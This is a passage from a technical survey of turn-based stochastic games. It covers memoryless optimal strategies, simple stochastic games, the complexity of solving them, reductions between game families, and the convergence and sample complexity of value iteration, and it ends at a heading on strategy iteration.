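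Their proof compares the endless game with a finite one that stops as soon as a player returns to a position from which the same player has already moved. The payoff of the finite game is the average of the numbers around the loop. Because this game is finite, it has a value v. An optimal strategy for it also works in the endless game if, whenever a loop closes, the player continues as if the loop had never happened. The endless play then breaks up into loops, plus a leftover of bounded length whose effect on the average goes to zero as T grows. The average of each loop is at least v if the player is maximizing and at most v if the player is minimizing, so the two games have the same value.

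The proof removes the need for memory by changing the finite game so that everything before the first arrival at some position a is forgotten. The value stays the same because a long-run average doesn't depend on how a play begins. In the changed game, any return to a ends the play, so the player who moves there needs only one of the arrows leaving a. The others can be deleted, and the argument can be repeated at the next position until no choices remain.

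The theorem would fail for the finite game if play stopped when the pawn returned to any earlier position, no matter whose turn it was. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski give a small graph on which, under that rule, one player can secure at least 1/3 with memory but at most 0 without it. *Memoryless determinacy of parity and mean payoff games* (Björklund, Sandberg and Vorobyov, 2004) later gave a direct proof by induction that uses only the finite game. Ohlmann (2023) points out in *Positionality of mean-payoff games on infinite graphs* that all the known proofs need the graph to be finite, and on infinite graphs the result can fail.

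### Reaching a target: simple stochastic games

Condon's *The complexity of stochastic games* (1992) studies a simplified form of these games, the simple stochastic game. The states are max, min and average vertices, plus a 1-sink and a 0-sink where play ends. At an average vertex, play follows one of two arrows, each with probability 1/2. Max tries to reach the 1-sink, and endless play counts as a loss for Max. Reachability is a special case of the average-payoff objective, so both players have pure stationary optimal strategies.

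Without rewards, the optimality equations look simpler than before, but they can have many solutions. The value of a state is the largest, smallest or average value of its successors, and the sinks have values 1 and 0. Suppose Max owns a state s with one arrow back to s and another to an average vertex that leads to each sink with probability 1/2. The equation is v(s) = max(v(s), 1/2). Every number from 1/2 to 1 solves it, but the true value is 1/2. If Min owns s instead, the equation is v(s) = min(v(s), 1/2). Every number from 0 to 1/2 solves it, but the true value is 0 because Min can stay at s forever.

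A guess of 0.8 at Max's state satisfies the equations because the guess itself makes staying seem worth 0.8, while leaving is worth only 0.5. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (2023) traces such false solutions to sets of states where play can remain forever, the guess solves the equations, and both players prefer staying to leaving. When only Min has choices, Zielonka prevents the problem by first finding the states from which Min can avoid the target forever and fixing their value at 0. This doesn't help with Max's loop, where the true value is positive.

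Condon's stopping condition removes both kinds of loop. A game is stopping if the play reaches a sink with probability 1 whatever the players do. To show that the equations then have only one solution, we build a collection of vertices, starting with the two sinks. Each round adds every average vertex with an arrow into the collection and every max or min vertex whose arrows all lead into it. If some vertices never joined, the players could together keep the play among them forever, which the condition forbids. So all n other vertices join within n rounds, and from any of them the play reaches a sink within n steps with probability at least 1/2ⁿ.

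If two guesses agree at the sinks and differ by at most d elsewhere, then applying T n times to each gives results that differ by at most (1 − 1/2ⁿ)d. This is because the guesses act as final payments in a game of n steps, and they matter only if the play has not yet reached a sink. A single application of T may not shrink the distance, but n applications do, which is enough for a unique fixed point. *Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games* (2023) uses the same fact for a variant with risk-averse players.

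Any simple stochastic game becomes a stopping game if each move leads to the 0-sink with a small extra probability ε. This is discounting with γ = 1 − ε. In the example with Max's loop, the only solution becomes (1−ε)²/2, which tends to the true value 1/2. As with Blackwell optimality, a pair of strategies that is optimal for every sufficiently small ε is optimal in the original game.

### How far the result extends

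Some payoffs other than average and reachability don't admit pure stationary optimal strategies. Gimbert and Kelmendi show that Max has such a strategy whenever the payoff is both shift-invariant and submixing. A payoff is shift-invariant if removing a finite beginning of a play never changes its payoff, and submixing if interleaving two plays never gives more than the larger of their two payoffs. The limsup average has both properties.

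The proof explains why Max doesn't need to alternate between actions. At a state where Max has several actions, it splits them into two groups, which gives two smaller games. Any play of the full game can be cut at its visits to this state, and each piece then belongs to one of the smaller games. During each piece, Min follows a good strategy for the game that piece belongs to. If Max switches between the groups forever, the play interleaves a play of each game, so the submixing property ensures that Max gets no more than in the smaller game that is better for Max. Max can therefore drop one group, and repeating this leaves one action per state.

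These conditions concern only Max. *Pure and Stationary Optimal Strategies in Perfect-Information Stochastic Games with Global Preferences* (Gimbert and Zielonka, 2016) gives a condition that covers both players. If Max has pure stationary optimal strategies in every game where Max moves alone, and Min has them in every game where Min moves alone, then both have them in every two-player game. Derman proved the one-player case for average payoffs in 1962, so this result gives another proof of the Liggett–Lippman theorem.

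Checking only Max's one-player games is not enough. Gimbert and Kelmendi construct a payoff that is 0 if the play eventually follows the pattern a, two b's, a, four b's, a, six b's and so on, and 1 otherwise. When Max plays alone, every stationary strategy is optimal. Max needs memory or randomisation against an opponent, because Min can complete the pattern against any pure stationary strategy.

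Combining two objectives can make infinite memory necessary. A parity condition gives each state a whole number, its colour, and requires the largest colour that occurs infinitely often to be even. Dantam and Mayr (2026), in *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games*, discuss plays that must satisfy such a condition and also have a long-run average of at least 0. Suppose Max has no opponent and can either rest in a state of colour 1 for a reward of 0 or make a trip to a state of colour 2 for a reward of −1. Max must make infinitely many trips, but at a vanishing rate. Travelling at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on works, because after a million steps Max has made only about 20 trips and the average is about −0.00002. A pure strategy with finite memory eventually repeats itself, so it either stops travelling, which violates the parity condition, or travels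 at a fixed rate, which keeps the average below 0.

Simpler strategies suffice if the average must be strictly positive. Dantam and Mayr show that Max then has an optimal memoryless randomised strategy when there is no opponent, and that in two-player games a randomising Max needs exactly as many memory states as there are even colours. They also show that Gimbert and Zielonka's condition does not carry over to randomised strategies. For one shift-invariant objective, each player has an optimal stationary strategy, possibly randomised, in every one-player game, yet Max needs infinite memory in some two-player games.

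Pure memoryless strategies can also fail when Max must control several averages at once, as *The Multiple Dimensions of Mean Payoff Games* explains. Suppose Max chooses at each step between the reward pairs (2, −1) and (−1, 2) and wants both averages to be positive. Repeating either choice forever makes one average −1, while alternating between them makes both averages 1/2.

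## How hard was the problem thought to be?

Shapley's theorem and its undiscounted counterparts guarantee that at least one of exponentially many strategy pairs is optimal, but they don't identify which. The proof for discounted games doesn't help, since it gives the values only as the limit of an infinite sequence. For decades nobody had a polynomial-time method for games whose discount factor is part of the input, although the problem can be solved in polynomial time when one of the players has no choices.

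### One player alone

Suppose Max owns every state. Call a list w, with one number for each state, an overestimate if every w(s) is at least the worth of each action at s, with worths computed from w itself. Applying the Shapley operator T to an overestimate lowers it or leaves it unchanged. Since T never turns a smaller guess into a larger result, the next application can't raise it either, and the sequence descends to the true values v. So every overestimate is at least v in every state. Because v is an overestimate too, it is the smallest one, and this program finds it:

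minimise Σ w(s) over all states s,
subject to w(s) ≥ r(a) + γ · Σ p(u|a) w(u) for every state s and every action a at s.

This is a linear program, meaning that its objective and constraints are linear in the unknowns. It has n unknowns and m constraints, and general algorithms solve it in polynomial time, however close γ is to 1. Hansen and colleagues trace the method to d'Epenoux and Derman. If Min owns every state, the inequalities are reversed and the program maximises the sum.

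The program also computes a best reply. If Min commits to "pay" in the two-state game, the program for Max's best reply minimises x + y subject to x ≥ 1 + x/2, x ≥ x/4 + y/4 and y ≥ 6 + x/2. The last two constraints give 3x ≥ y ≥ 6 + x/2, so x is at least 12/5 and y at least 36/5. Both bounds are attainable, and they are the values of the game.

### Why the program fails for two players

When both players have choices, Max's states need lower bounds and Min's need upper bounds. In the two-state game the constraints are

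x ≥ 1 + x/2 and x ≥ x/4 + y/4 at A,
y ≤ 6 + x/2 and y ≤ 4 + y/2 at B.

The true values satisfy all four constraints, but so do the wrong values x = 10, y = 0. The optimality equations also require at least one constraint at each state to hold with equality, and the objective has to ensure this. But minimising x + y sends y to minus infinity, and maximising it sends x to infinity.

A natural repair is to minimise x − y, which pushes Max's numbers down and Min's up. This works in this game and gives the solution (12/5, 36/5). Now add two more copies of B, each with the same two actions, where "delay" returns to the same copy. Nothing changes for the players, and all three copies have value 36/5. But the program now minimises x minus the sum of three numbers, one for each copy, and each of these can rise by 1/2 when x rises by 1. Raising x by 1 can therefore lower the objective by 1/2, and the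 solution is x = 4 with 8 at every copy of B. These numbers satisfy all the constraints, but neither constraint at A is tight.

Other weights would fix this instance, and every game has weights that work, because its true values are a corner of the region that the constraints allow. But the right weights depend on which constraints are tight at that corner, which is what the program was meant to find.

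One could instead look for the smallest overestimate, as before. At a Min state, an overestimate only has to be at least the smallest worth, so at least one of the inequalities must hold. In the two-state game, (2.4, 7.2) and (6, 8) are both overestimates. Their midpoint (4.2, 7.6) is not, because its value at B, 7.6, is below both 8.1 and 7.8. If two points satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so does their midpoint. Therefore no set of linear constraints on these unknowns alone describes the overestimates.

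A quadratic program can express the choice between constraints. Condon studied one for simple stochastic games, which Křetínský, Ramneantu and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Algorithms for Simple Stochastic Games*, set out in full. It keeps the mixed constraints and minimises a sum with one term for each state, the product of the gaps in that state's two constraints. For the two-state game the objective is

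(x/2 − 1)(3x/4 − y/4) + (y − 6 − x/2)(y/2 − 4).

At a Max state both factors are at least 0, and at a Min state both are at most 0, so no term is negative. The sum is 0 exactly when every state has a tight constraint, that is, when the optimality equations hold. At the false solution (4, 8) the sum is 1.

Convex quadratic programs, whose objective never curves downwards, can be solved in polynomial time, but this program's objective can curve downwards. If many Max states choose between the same two successors, all of their products curve downwards when one successor's number rises and the other's falls. In tests by Křetínský and colleagues, the original program solved only 3 of 34 case studies within 15 minutes.

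### Short proofs for both answers

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions, such as "is the value of state s at least t?" P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. A question is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate, which is evidence of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, and nothing passes the check when the answer is "no". The definition of coNP is the same with "yes" and "no" exchanged. Finding a certificate may take much longer than checking it.

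Condon proved in *The complexity of stochastic games* that the question for simple stochastic games is in both classes. The argument for discounted games is as follows:

- If the value is at least t, the certificate is an optimal pure stationary strategy for Max. Once this strategy is fixed, Min faces a Markov decision process. The checker solves it by linear programming and confirms that the payoff from s is at least t even against Min's best reply. If the value is below t, every strategy of Max fails this test.
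- If the value is below t, the certificate is an optimal pure stationary strategy for Min, and the checker solves Max's remaining problem in the same way.

For example, "gamble" proves that state A is worth at least 2.3, since Min's best reply still leaves Max with 2.4. "Pay" proves that A is not worth 2.5. The proof depends on Shapley's theorem, because without it an optimal strategy might be too long to write down.

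This result makes it unlikely that the problem is NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. One problem in NP is deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables satisfies the formula. A satisfying assignment proves a "yes", but nobody knows how to give a short proof of "no" for every unsatisfiable formula. If the game problem were NP-hard, one could translate any unsatisfiable formula into a game, and one player's strategy would serve as the short proof. NP and coNP would then be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt.

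Membership in both classes doesn't prove that a fast algorithm exists. In *The complexity of mean payoff games on graphs*, Zwick and Paterson (1996) remarked that few natural problems were known to be in both classes but not known to be in P, and gave the example of testing whether a number is prime. Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena proved in 2002 that this problem is in P. Factoring whole numbers, stated as a yes-or-no question, is also in both classes, and much of public-key cryptography relies on the assumption that it is hard.

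### Certificates that are unique

A game can have several optimal strategies, so a "yes" can have many valid certificates. The class UP contains the questions in NP for which every "yes" has exactly one valid certificate, and coUP is the corresponding class for "no". In 1998 Marcin Jurdziński showed that deciding the winner of a parity game, in which Max wins exactly when the play satisfies a parity condition, is in both UP and coUP.

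For discounted games, the certificate is the list of values instead of a strategy. The checker substitutes the list into the optimality equations and compares its entry for s with t. The equations have only one solution, so only one list passes, provided the fractions are in lowest terms. In the two-state game, the list (12/5, 36/5) settles every question, whether the answer is "yes" or "no". The values must also be short, and *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) notes that for simple stochastic games their length is polynomial in that of the input. Reductions extend the result to other games. Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, credit Jurdziński with the result for mean-payoff games.

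### From parity games to simple stochastic games

A polynomial-time reduction turns each game of one type into a game of another type whose solution gives the solution of the original game. A fast algorithm for the second type therefore gives a fast algorithm for the first. A chain of such reductions connects four families of games, the first two of which have no chance moves.

**Reducing parity games to mean-payoff games.** Max wins a parity game if the largest colour that occurs infinitely often is even. The colours can be renumbered to lie between 0 and n, the number of states. Each state of colour d gets the reward (−n)ᵈ. When both players use pure stationary strategies, play ends in a loop of at most n states. If the largest colour d on the loop is even, a state of that colour contributes nᵈ and the other states can subtract at most (n−1)·nᵈ⁻¹, so the average reward is positive. If d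 is odd, the average is negative by the same argument. Max therefore wins the parity game exactly when the mean-payoff value is positive.

**Mean-payoff to discounted.** Suppose that the rewards are whole numbers between −W and W. Zwick and Paterson use

γ = 1 − 1/(4n³W).

A play under pure stationary strategies is a path leading into a loop, with at most n steps in total. In the discounted sum, rescaled by 1−γ, each step of a loop of length ℓ has weight at least (1 − n(1−γ))/ℓ, compared with 1/ℓ in the plain average. So the rescaled value differs from the mean-payoff value by at most 2nW(1−γ), which is 1/(2n²) for the γ used here. The mean-payoff value is the average around a loop, so it is a fraction with denominator at most n. Two different fractions of this kind are at least 1/(n(n−1)) apart, so rounding to the nearest one recovers the exact value.

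**Discounted to simple stochastic.** Shift and rescale the rewards so that they lie between 0 and 1, which doesn't affect the optimal strategies. Then replace every action by a lottery. With probability (1−γ)r the play goes to the 1-sink, where Max wins, and with probability (1−γ)(1−r) to the 0-sink, where Min wins. With the remaining probability γ it moves on as before. If V(s) is the probability that Max wins from s, an action at s is now worth

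(1−γ)r + γ · Σ p(u|a) V(u).

These are the old optimality equations multiplied by 1−γ, so V is the discounted value times 1−γ. Dividing the rewards of the two-state game by 6 gives the following lotteries:

| Action | To the 1-sink | To the 0-sink | Moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay | 1/12 | 5/12 | A 1/2 |
| gamble | 0 | 1/2 | A 1/4, B 1/4 |
| pay | 1/2 | 0 | A 1/2 |
| delay | 1/3 | 1/6 | B 1/2 |

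With optimal play, Max wins with probability 1/5 from A and 3/5 from B, which are 12/5 and 36/5 times 1/2, divided by 6.

Condon's games allow only fair coins, so these lotteries must be converted into coin tosses. For a probability of 1/3, two coins are tossed; one of the four outcomes means "yes", two mean "no", and the fourth means tossing again. Condon's conversion could produce a game whose size grew in proportion to the denominators. Zwick and Paterson group the outcomes by the binary digits of the probabilities, so the number of coin tosses grows only with the number of digits.

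The reductions always keep the input short, but they produce discount factors extremely close to 1, so all the difficulty of parity games can come from the digits of γ. For example, a parity game with ten states and colours up to 10 leads to rewards as large as 10¹⁰, and 1/(1−γ) is then 40 trillion.

Zwick and Paterson reduced discounted games without chance to simple stochastic games. Gurvich and Miltersen extended this reduction to games with chance and combined it with their explicit threshold for Blackwell optimality. Simple stochastic games are a special case of mean-payoff games with chance, so the reductions form a circle. *The Complexity of Solving Stochastic Games on Graphs* (Andersson and Miltersen, 2009) added parity games with chance to it. A polynomial-time algorithm for any of these families with chance would therefore give one for all of them, and for parity and mean-payoff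 games without chance.

An algorithm is pseudopolynomial if its running time is polynomial in the size of the numbers in its input, rather than in their length. Zwick and Paterson gave such an algorithm for mean-payoff games without chance. For games with chance, Gurvich and Miltersen point out that, because of the circle, a pseudopolynomial algorithm would imply a polynomial one, since a simple stochastic game contains no number more complicated than 1/2.

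No known reduction goes in the opposite direction, from games with chance to games without, and Zwick and Paterson believed that mean-payoff games were the easier problem. Parity games did get a faster algorithm first. *Unique End of Potential Line* (2018) describes their quasipolynomial algorithm as a recent breakthrough, while the best methods for the other three families still took randomised subexponential time.

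### Semidefinite programming

Linear programs can't describe the overestimates, but semidefinite programs, a richer kind of convex program, can come close. A semidefinite program requires a symmetric matrix, whose entries are linear in the unknowns, to have no negative eigenvalues. In *Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Programming* (2025), Bodirsky, Loho and Skomra showed how to turn any stochastic mean-payoff game into such programs in polynomial time.

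They start from a stopping simple stochastic game and ask whether state k has a value of at least 1/2. The answer is "yes" exactly when some list x has x(k) ≥ 1/2, suitable values at the sinks, and every other entry at most the maximum, minimum or average of its successors' entries, according to the type of the state. The constraint for a maximum isn't convex, for the same reason as before. Now write z = bˣ for a very large number b. The three constraints become:

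- z₀ ≤ z₁ + z₂ at a Max state
- z₀ ≤ z₁ and z₀ ≤ z₂ at a Min state
- z₀² ≤ z₁z₂ at an average state

The first is only approximate, since a sum of two powers can be twice the larger one. The error in x is at most log 2/log b, which is negligible when b is large enough. The last means that the matrix with rows (z₁, z₀) and (z₀, z₂) has no negative eigenvalues. All three can therefore be used as constraints in a semidefinite program.

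The number b has to be so large that writing it out would take exponentially many digits. Bodirsky and colleagues avoid this by using the duality theory of semidefinite programs to define the huge coefficients through small auxiliary constraints.

The reduction showed that a polynomial-time test for whether a semidefinite program has a solution would give a polynomial-time algorithm for all of these games. It did not yield a fast algorithm, because nobody knew whether that decision problem is in P, or even in NP. Solvers approximate semidefinite programs well in practice, but deciding exactly is harder to analyze, partly because the smallest solution can have exponentially many digits.

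### When the values are known but the strategies are not

The values give optimal strategies directly in a discounted game, but not in a game with long-run average payoffs, as the earlier example of "go" and "wait" showed. Zwick and Paterson asked whether strategies are harder to find than values, and Andersson and Miltersen later asked how hard it is to recover the strategies from the values. In October 2026 Dorfman and Zwick proved that for mean-payoff games without chance, recovering the strategies is as hard as solving the game without being given the values, up to polynomial factors. Mamino had already shown this for games with chance.

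The proof builds a game whose values are known in advance. It starts from any mean-payoff game G and lets Max jump from the middle of any move to any state, for a very large penalty. One penalty doesn't affect a long-run average, so every state now has value μ, the largest value in G. Swapping the players and negating the rewards gives a second game in which every state has value −μ. In the combined game, the players alternate between a move in one game and a move in the other. Every state then has value 0, so knowing the values gives no information. But the optimal strategies contain enough information to solve G, which the proof extracts by repeatedly deleting actions and finding optimal strategies again.

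Even knowing an optimal strategy for one player does not directly give one for the other, because a best reply to an optimal strategy need not be optimal. Suppose Min can stay at a state M for 0, or move to Max's state X for a reward of −1. At X, Max can stay for 0 or return to M for 0. All values are 0, and "always stay" is optimal for Min. Returning to M is a best reply to it, but it is not optimal for Max, because Min could lower the average reward to −1/2 by moving to X every time.

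### Why it resisted for so long

Given either player's optimal strategy, linear programming finds the values. But the number of strategies to try is exponential, and the condition that links the two players' halves of the problem has no convex description in the original unknowns. This ruled out the most direct use of linear programming, the standard tool for problems in which both yes and no answers have short proofs.

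Several early claims of success were wrong. Zwick and Paterson report that Gurvich, Karzanov and Khachiyan, who introduced an algorithm for mean-payoff games in the 1980s, ended their paper by asserting that a polynomial one existed. Karzanov later told Zwick and Paterson that this was a mistake. Zwick and Paterson also refuted Lozovanu's claimed strongly polynomial algorithm with a four-state counterexample. They still conjectured that mean-payoff games are in P, and suggested that proving it might need new techniques. In 2010 Hansen and colleagues listed as open whether the games can be solved in polynomial time, both when they are undiscounted and when the discount factor is part of the input. The question stayed open until the polynomial-time algorithm of November 2026.

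## How does value iteration work, and how long does it take?

Value iteration starts with a guess at the values and applies the Shapley operator T repeatedly until the numbers are accurate enough. Richard Bellman introduced the one-player version in 1957. If the first guess is 0 in every state, the list after k rounds holds the values of the game that stops after k steps.

### How the error shrinks

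Because T is a contraction and leaves the true values unchanged, the error after k rounds is at most γᵏ times the error of the first guess. If all rewards lie between −M and M and the first guess is 0, that initial error is at most M/(1−γ). Since γᵏ is at most e^(−k(1−γ)), the error falls to ε within

ln(M/((1−γ)ε)) / (1−γ)

rounds. Each further decimal digit of accuracy costs at most 2.3/(1−γ) rounds, which is 23 for γ = 0.9 and 2.3 million for γ = 0.999999. One round computes the worth of all m actions and takes about mn multiplications.

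In the two-state game with γ = 1/2, the values are 2.4 at A and 7.2 at B. Value iteration starting from (0, 0) gives the following rounds.

| Round k | A | B | Best actions | Largest error | Bound 7.2/2ᵏ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | stay, delay | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6 | stay, delay | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 6.75 | gamble, pay | 0.525 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 2.156 | 6.938 | gamble, pay | 0.263 | 0.45 |
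| 5 | 2.273 | 7.078 | gamble, pay | 0.127 | 0.225 |

"Stay" and "delay" are the right choices when only one or two steps remain, but they are wrong in the endless game. From the third round on, the best actions in each round are also optimal in the endless game.

A solver doesn't know the true values, so it can't measure its error directly. By the contraction property, the error is at most γ/(1−γ) times the largest change in any state's value in the last iteration. The version in Hansen and colleagues stops when this change is smaller than a chosen threshold, but the error can be larger than the threshold. With γ = 0.99 and a last change of 0.01, the error can be as large as 0.99.

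### How good is the resulting strategy?

To get a strategy from an approximate list w, each player picks the action that looks best under w. If w is off by at most δ in every state, the worth computed from it for any action is off by at most γδ. Max's choice looks at least as good as the best action, so its true worth is at most 2γδ below the best. By the earlier bound for nearly optimal play, the strategy guarantees Max at least the value minus 2γδ/(1−γ). For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this allows a loss of 1.98.

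The loss is zero if one action leads by more than 2γδ, because the errors are then too small to reverse the order. After round 5 in the example, the last change in the values is 0.141, so δ and 2γδ are both at most 0.141. "Gamble" leads "stay" by 0.201 and "pay" leads "delay" by 0.402, which proves that "gamble" and "pay" are optimal. After round 4, the lead at A is only 0.195 and the bound on 2γδ is 0.281, so this test can't yet prove that the actions are optimal.

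Min can also avoid the factor 1/(1−γ) by approaching the values from above. Suppose w is an overestimate, meaning that Tw is at most w in every state, and Min plays the actions that look best under w. The settlement argument from the existence proof then shows that this strategy holds Max to at most w, so the strategy's error is no larger than the error of w. Value iteration produces such an overestimate in every round if it starts at M/(1−γ) in every state. The same argument works for Max from below.

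### From an approximation to the exact answer

Value iteration usually never reaches the exact values, but it only has to get close enough to identify the optimal actions. Solving n linear equations then gives the values exactly.

Every best-looking action is optimal once 2γδ is smaller than any possible nonzero difference between the worths of two actions at the same state. In the example, the equations for "gamble" and "pay" become 3x − y = 0 and −x + 2y = 12 after clearing fractions. Their determinant is 5, so by Cramer's rule both values are whole multiples of 1/5. In general, suppose each action's equation can be cleared of fractions by multiplying it by a whole number no larger than D. The determinant is then a whole number below (2D)ⁿ, because the absolute values of the entries in each row add up to less than 2D. If two actions at a state have different worths, the worths therefore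 differ by at least 1/(D²(2D)ⁿ), so it is enough for 2γδ to be smaller than this.

In the example, D is 4 and the required accuracy is 1/1024. If we know only that the rewards are at most 6, we can be sure of this accuracy after 14 rounds, although the right actions appear in the third. Chatterjee, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove a similar threshold for a wider class of equations in *Algorithms for Linear Equations with Min and Max Operators*.

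The required accuracy has about n·log D digits, so the number of rounds is roughly (n·log D + log(M/(1−γ)))/(1−γ). If γ is fixed, this is polynomial in the input length, but not strongly polynomial, because it grows with the number of digits in the input. Hansen and colleagues credit Michael Littman with a polynomial bound of this kind, obtained essentially by value iteration.

When γ is part of the input, 1/(1−γ) can be exponential in the input size, and value iteration can take that long even on simple games. Suppose Max can either collect a reward of 2³⁹ once and nothing afterwards, or move to a state that gives a reward of 1 in every round forever. If γ = 1 − 2⁻⁴⁰, the second option is worth almost 2⁴⁰, about twice as much as the first. But starting from 0, the estimate for that state rises by at most 1 per round, so value iteration selects the wrong action for about 760 billion rounds,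 although each number in the game fits in 41 binary digits. Methods whose running time grows only with log(1/(1−γ)) must find the fixed point in a different way.

### Mean-payoff games without chance

To estimate long-run averages, Zwick and Paterson apply the same updates without discounting, starting from 0. After k rounds the list holds the values of the k-step game, which they divide by k.

We can bound the error by splitting the play into loops and at most n leftover moves, as in Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's proof. When Max follows an optimal pure stationary strategy, the average reward in every loop is at least the value v. If the rewards are whole numbers between −W and W, the total reward over k moves is therefore at least kv − 2nW. The same argument for Min gives the opposite bound, so the estimate is within 2nW/k of v.

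After k = 4n³W rounds, the error is at most 1/(2n²), and rounding gives the exact value, as in the reduction to discounted games. Value iteration checks every action once per round, so the computation takes about n³mW steps. Deciding only whether the value is above, below or equal to a given whole number takes 4n²W rounds.

This bound is pseudopolynomial. With 100 states, 4 million rounds are enough if the rewards are −1, 0 and 1, but the bound rises to 4 trillion if the rewards go up to a million. Value iteration can need on the order of n³W rounds. In Zwick and Paterson's example, two loops of lengths n−1 and n have averages so close that it takes that many rounds to tell them apart.

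### Chance makes it exponential even with small numbers

In games with chance, value iteration can be slow even if every chance move is a fair coin toss. In *Solving simple stochastic games with few coin toss positions*, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen (2011) analyse a chain of r coin-toss positions, similar to an earlier example of Condon's. Tails moves the play one place closer to the target, and heads sends it back to the start. The play reaches the target after r tails in a row, which happens with probability 1, so every position has value 1.

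After k rounds, the estimate for the starting position is the probability that k tosses contain r tails in a row. For r = 20, the estimate is about 0.38 after a million rounds and comes within one millionth of 1 after about 29 million. Adding twenty more positions multiplies these round counts by about a million.

Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen also use value iteration to solve games with few coin-toss positions but many other positions. Their algorithm exactly solves the part without chance between tosses, so each round corresponds to one toss rather than one move. They prove that the chain is the slowest game with r coin-toss positions for this algorithm. About 7r·2ʳ rounds are always enough to reduce the error to 2⁻⁵ʳ. The values are fractions with denominators of at most 4ʳ, so the algorithm can then round to the exact answer. With ten coin-toss positions, it needs at most about 72,000 rounds,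 however many other positions there are.

For stopping games, the older analysis bounds the number of rounds by the inverse of the probability that play ends within n steps. Chatterjee and colleagues refine this analysis using the spectral gap, the difference between the two largest eigenvalues of a transition matrix.

### Stopping rules with a guaranteed error

Many programs stop when two successive lists are almost equal. Without discounting, this test can stop the program while its estimates are still far from the true values. On the chain with r = 20 and a threshold of one millionth, it stops after round 20, when the estimate for the start is about 0.000001 and the true value is 1. *Value iteration for simple stochastic games* (Eisentraut, Kelmendi and colleagues, 2022) reports that the verification tool PRISM-games used this rule and could return arbitrarily imprecise results.

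A safer stopping rule is to run two iterations, one from below and one from above, and stop when they are close. The lower one starts at 0 everywhere except at the target and converges to the value. The upper one starts at 1 and can converge to a solution of the optimality equations that is not the value.

Eisentraut and colleagues give an example in which the upper bounds never converge to the value. Min owns a state p whose only action leads to q. At q, Max can return to p or take a lottery that leads to the target, to a losing state or back to q, each with probability 1/3. Both states have value 1/2. If their upper bounds start at 1, the update at q computes 2/3 for the lottery and 1 for returning to p. Max takes the larger number, so both bounds stay at 1.

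The repaired algorithm finds sets of states where the play can stay forever and lowers their upper bounds to the bound given by Max's best exit. In the example, the upper bound at q falls to 2/3, then 5/9, then 14/27, while the lower bound rises to 1/3, 4/9 and 13/27, so the gap shrinks by a factor of 3 in each round.

If only one player has choices, merging each such set into a single state is enough. With two players, Min may be able to stop play that starts in some states of a set from reaching the set's best exit, so states in the same set can have different values. The algorithm of Eisentraut and colleagues therefore searches for smaller sets whose states share the same best exit, and repeats the search as the bounds improve.

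In tests by Křetínský and colleagues, the extra work was usually negligible, and the algorithm solved a model with 400,000 states in 10 seconds. Value iteration without guarantees failed on three of the models. Křetínský and colleagues also explain that forcing the game to stop, by adding a small probability of losing at every move, isn't practical because that probability has to be below (1/4)ⁿ in a game with n states. With 27 states, this is already smaller than the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic.

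The two-sided rule doesn't speed up convergence. On the coin-toss chain, the upper bound equals the true value from the start, but the lower bound still needs millions of rounds to converge. The rule does keep the program from stopping too early.

### When the probabilities are unknown

Value iteration also works if a program can't read the transition probabilities but can sample from them, for example by running a simulator. Analyses usually assume a generative model, which returns a random next state for any chosen action. Efficiency is then measured by the number of samples needed to find strategies that are within ε of optimal with high probability.

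A direct approach replaces each expected value by an average over fresh samples in every round. With rewards between 0 and 1, this takes on the order of 1/((1−γ)⁷ε²) samples per action:

- Values can be as large as 1/(1−γ), and sampling errors build up over about 1/(1−γ) rounds, so each round needs about 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples.
- Drawing new samples in every round costs another factor of 1/(1−γ).
- Turning values into strategies can multiply the error by 1/(1−γ), which costs a further factor of 1/(1−γ)².

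*Solving Discounted Stochastic Two-Player Games with Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexity* (Sidford, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reduces this to 1/((1−γ)³ε²) per action, up to logarithmic factors, for ε below 1. For γ = 0.99, the power of 1/(1−γ) in the bound falls from 10¹⁴ to 10⁶.

Their algorithm estimates the expected values for the starting list once, with many samples, and then samples only the small changes from that list. It shifts every estimate upwards so that the lists remain overestimates, which makes Min's strategy as accurate as the values. A second run, which starts from below and shifts the estimates downwards, finds Max's strategy. The last saving comes from the analysis. The sampling error at a step depends on how much the next state's value varies, and this variation can't be large at every step because the variance of the whole payoff is limited.

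Azar and colleagues proved in 2013 that, even with one player, no method can use fewer samples, apart from logarithmic factors. An opponent therefore adds almost nothing to the number of samples needed. The one-player proof of the upper bound doesn't carry over directly, because it relies on an inequality that fails when the operator contains both maxima and minima. Sidford and colleagues get around this by comparing the iterates with an auxiliary strategy that changes over time.

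Cui and Yang (2020), in *Minimax Sample Complexity for Turn-based Stochastic Game*, reach the same bound with a simpler method. They sample every action equally often, build a game from the observed frequencies and solve it with any algorithm. Their result covers every ε up to 1/(1−γ), and at that largest value about 1/(1−γ) samples per action are enough. The analysis is difficult because the computed strategies depend on the same samples that determine the errors. To handle this, Cui and Yang add small random changes to the rewards, which separate the best action from the second best and leave only a limited set of strategies to consider.

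If the best action in every state is better than every other action by at least Δ, about 1/((1−γ)³Δ²) samples per action are enough to find the optimal strategies exactly. In the two-state game, with rewards divided by 6, Δ is 1/30, which gives 7,200 samples per action, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Later improvements are for the one-player case. *Truncated Variance Reduced Value Iteration* (2024) halves the error in about 2.1/(1−γ) rounds, with memory roughly proportional to the number of actions. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (November 2026) narrowed the gap between the upper and lower bounds from a logarithmic factor to a constant factor, for both discounted and average rewards.

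## How does strategy iteration work, and why is it fast for a fixed discount factor?

Even for a fixed discount factor γ, value iteration needs more rounds when the numbers in the game have more digits. Strategy iteration avoids this by moving from one pure stationary strategy to a better one and computing the exact values each one guarantees. For a fixed γ, the bound on its number of rounds depends only on the number of states and actions.

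### The algorithm

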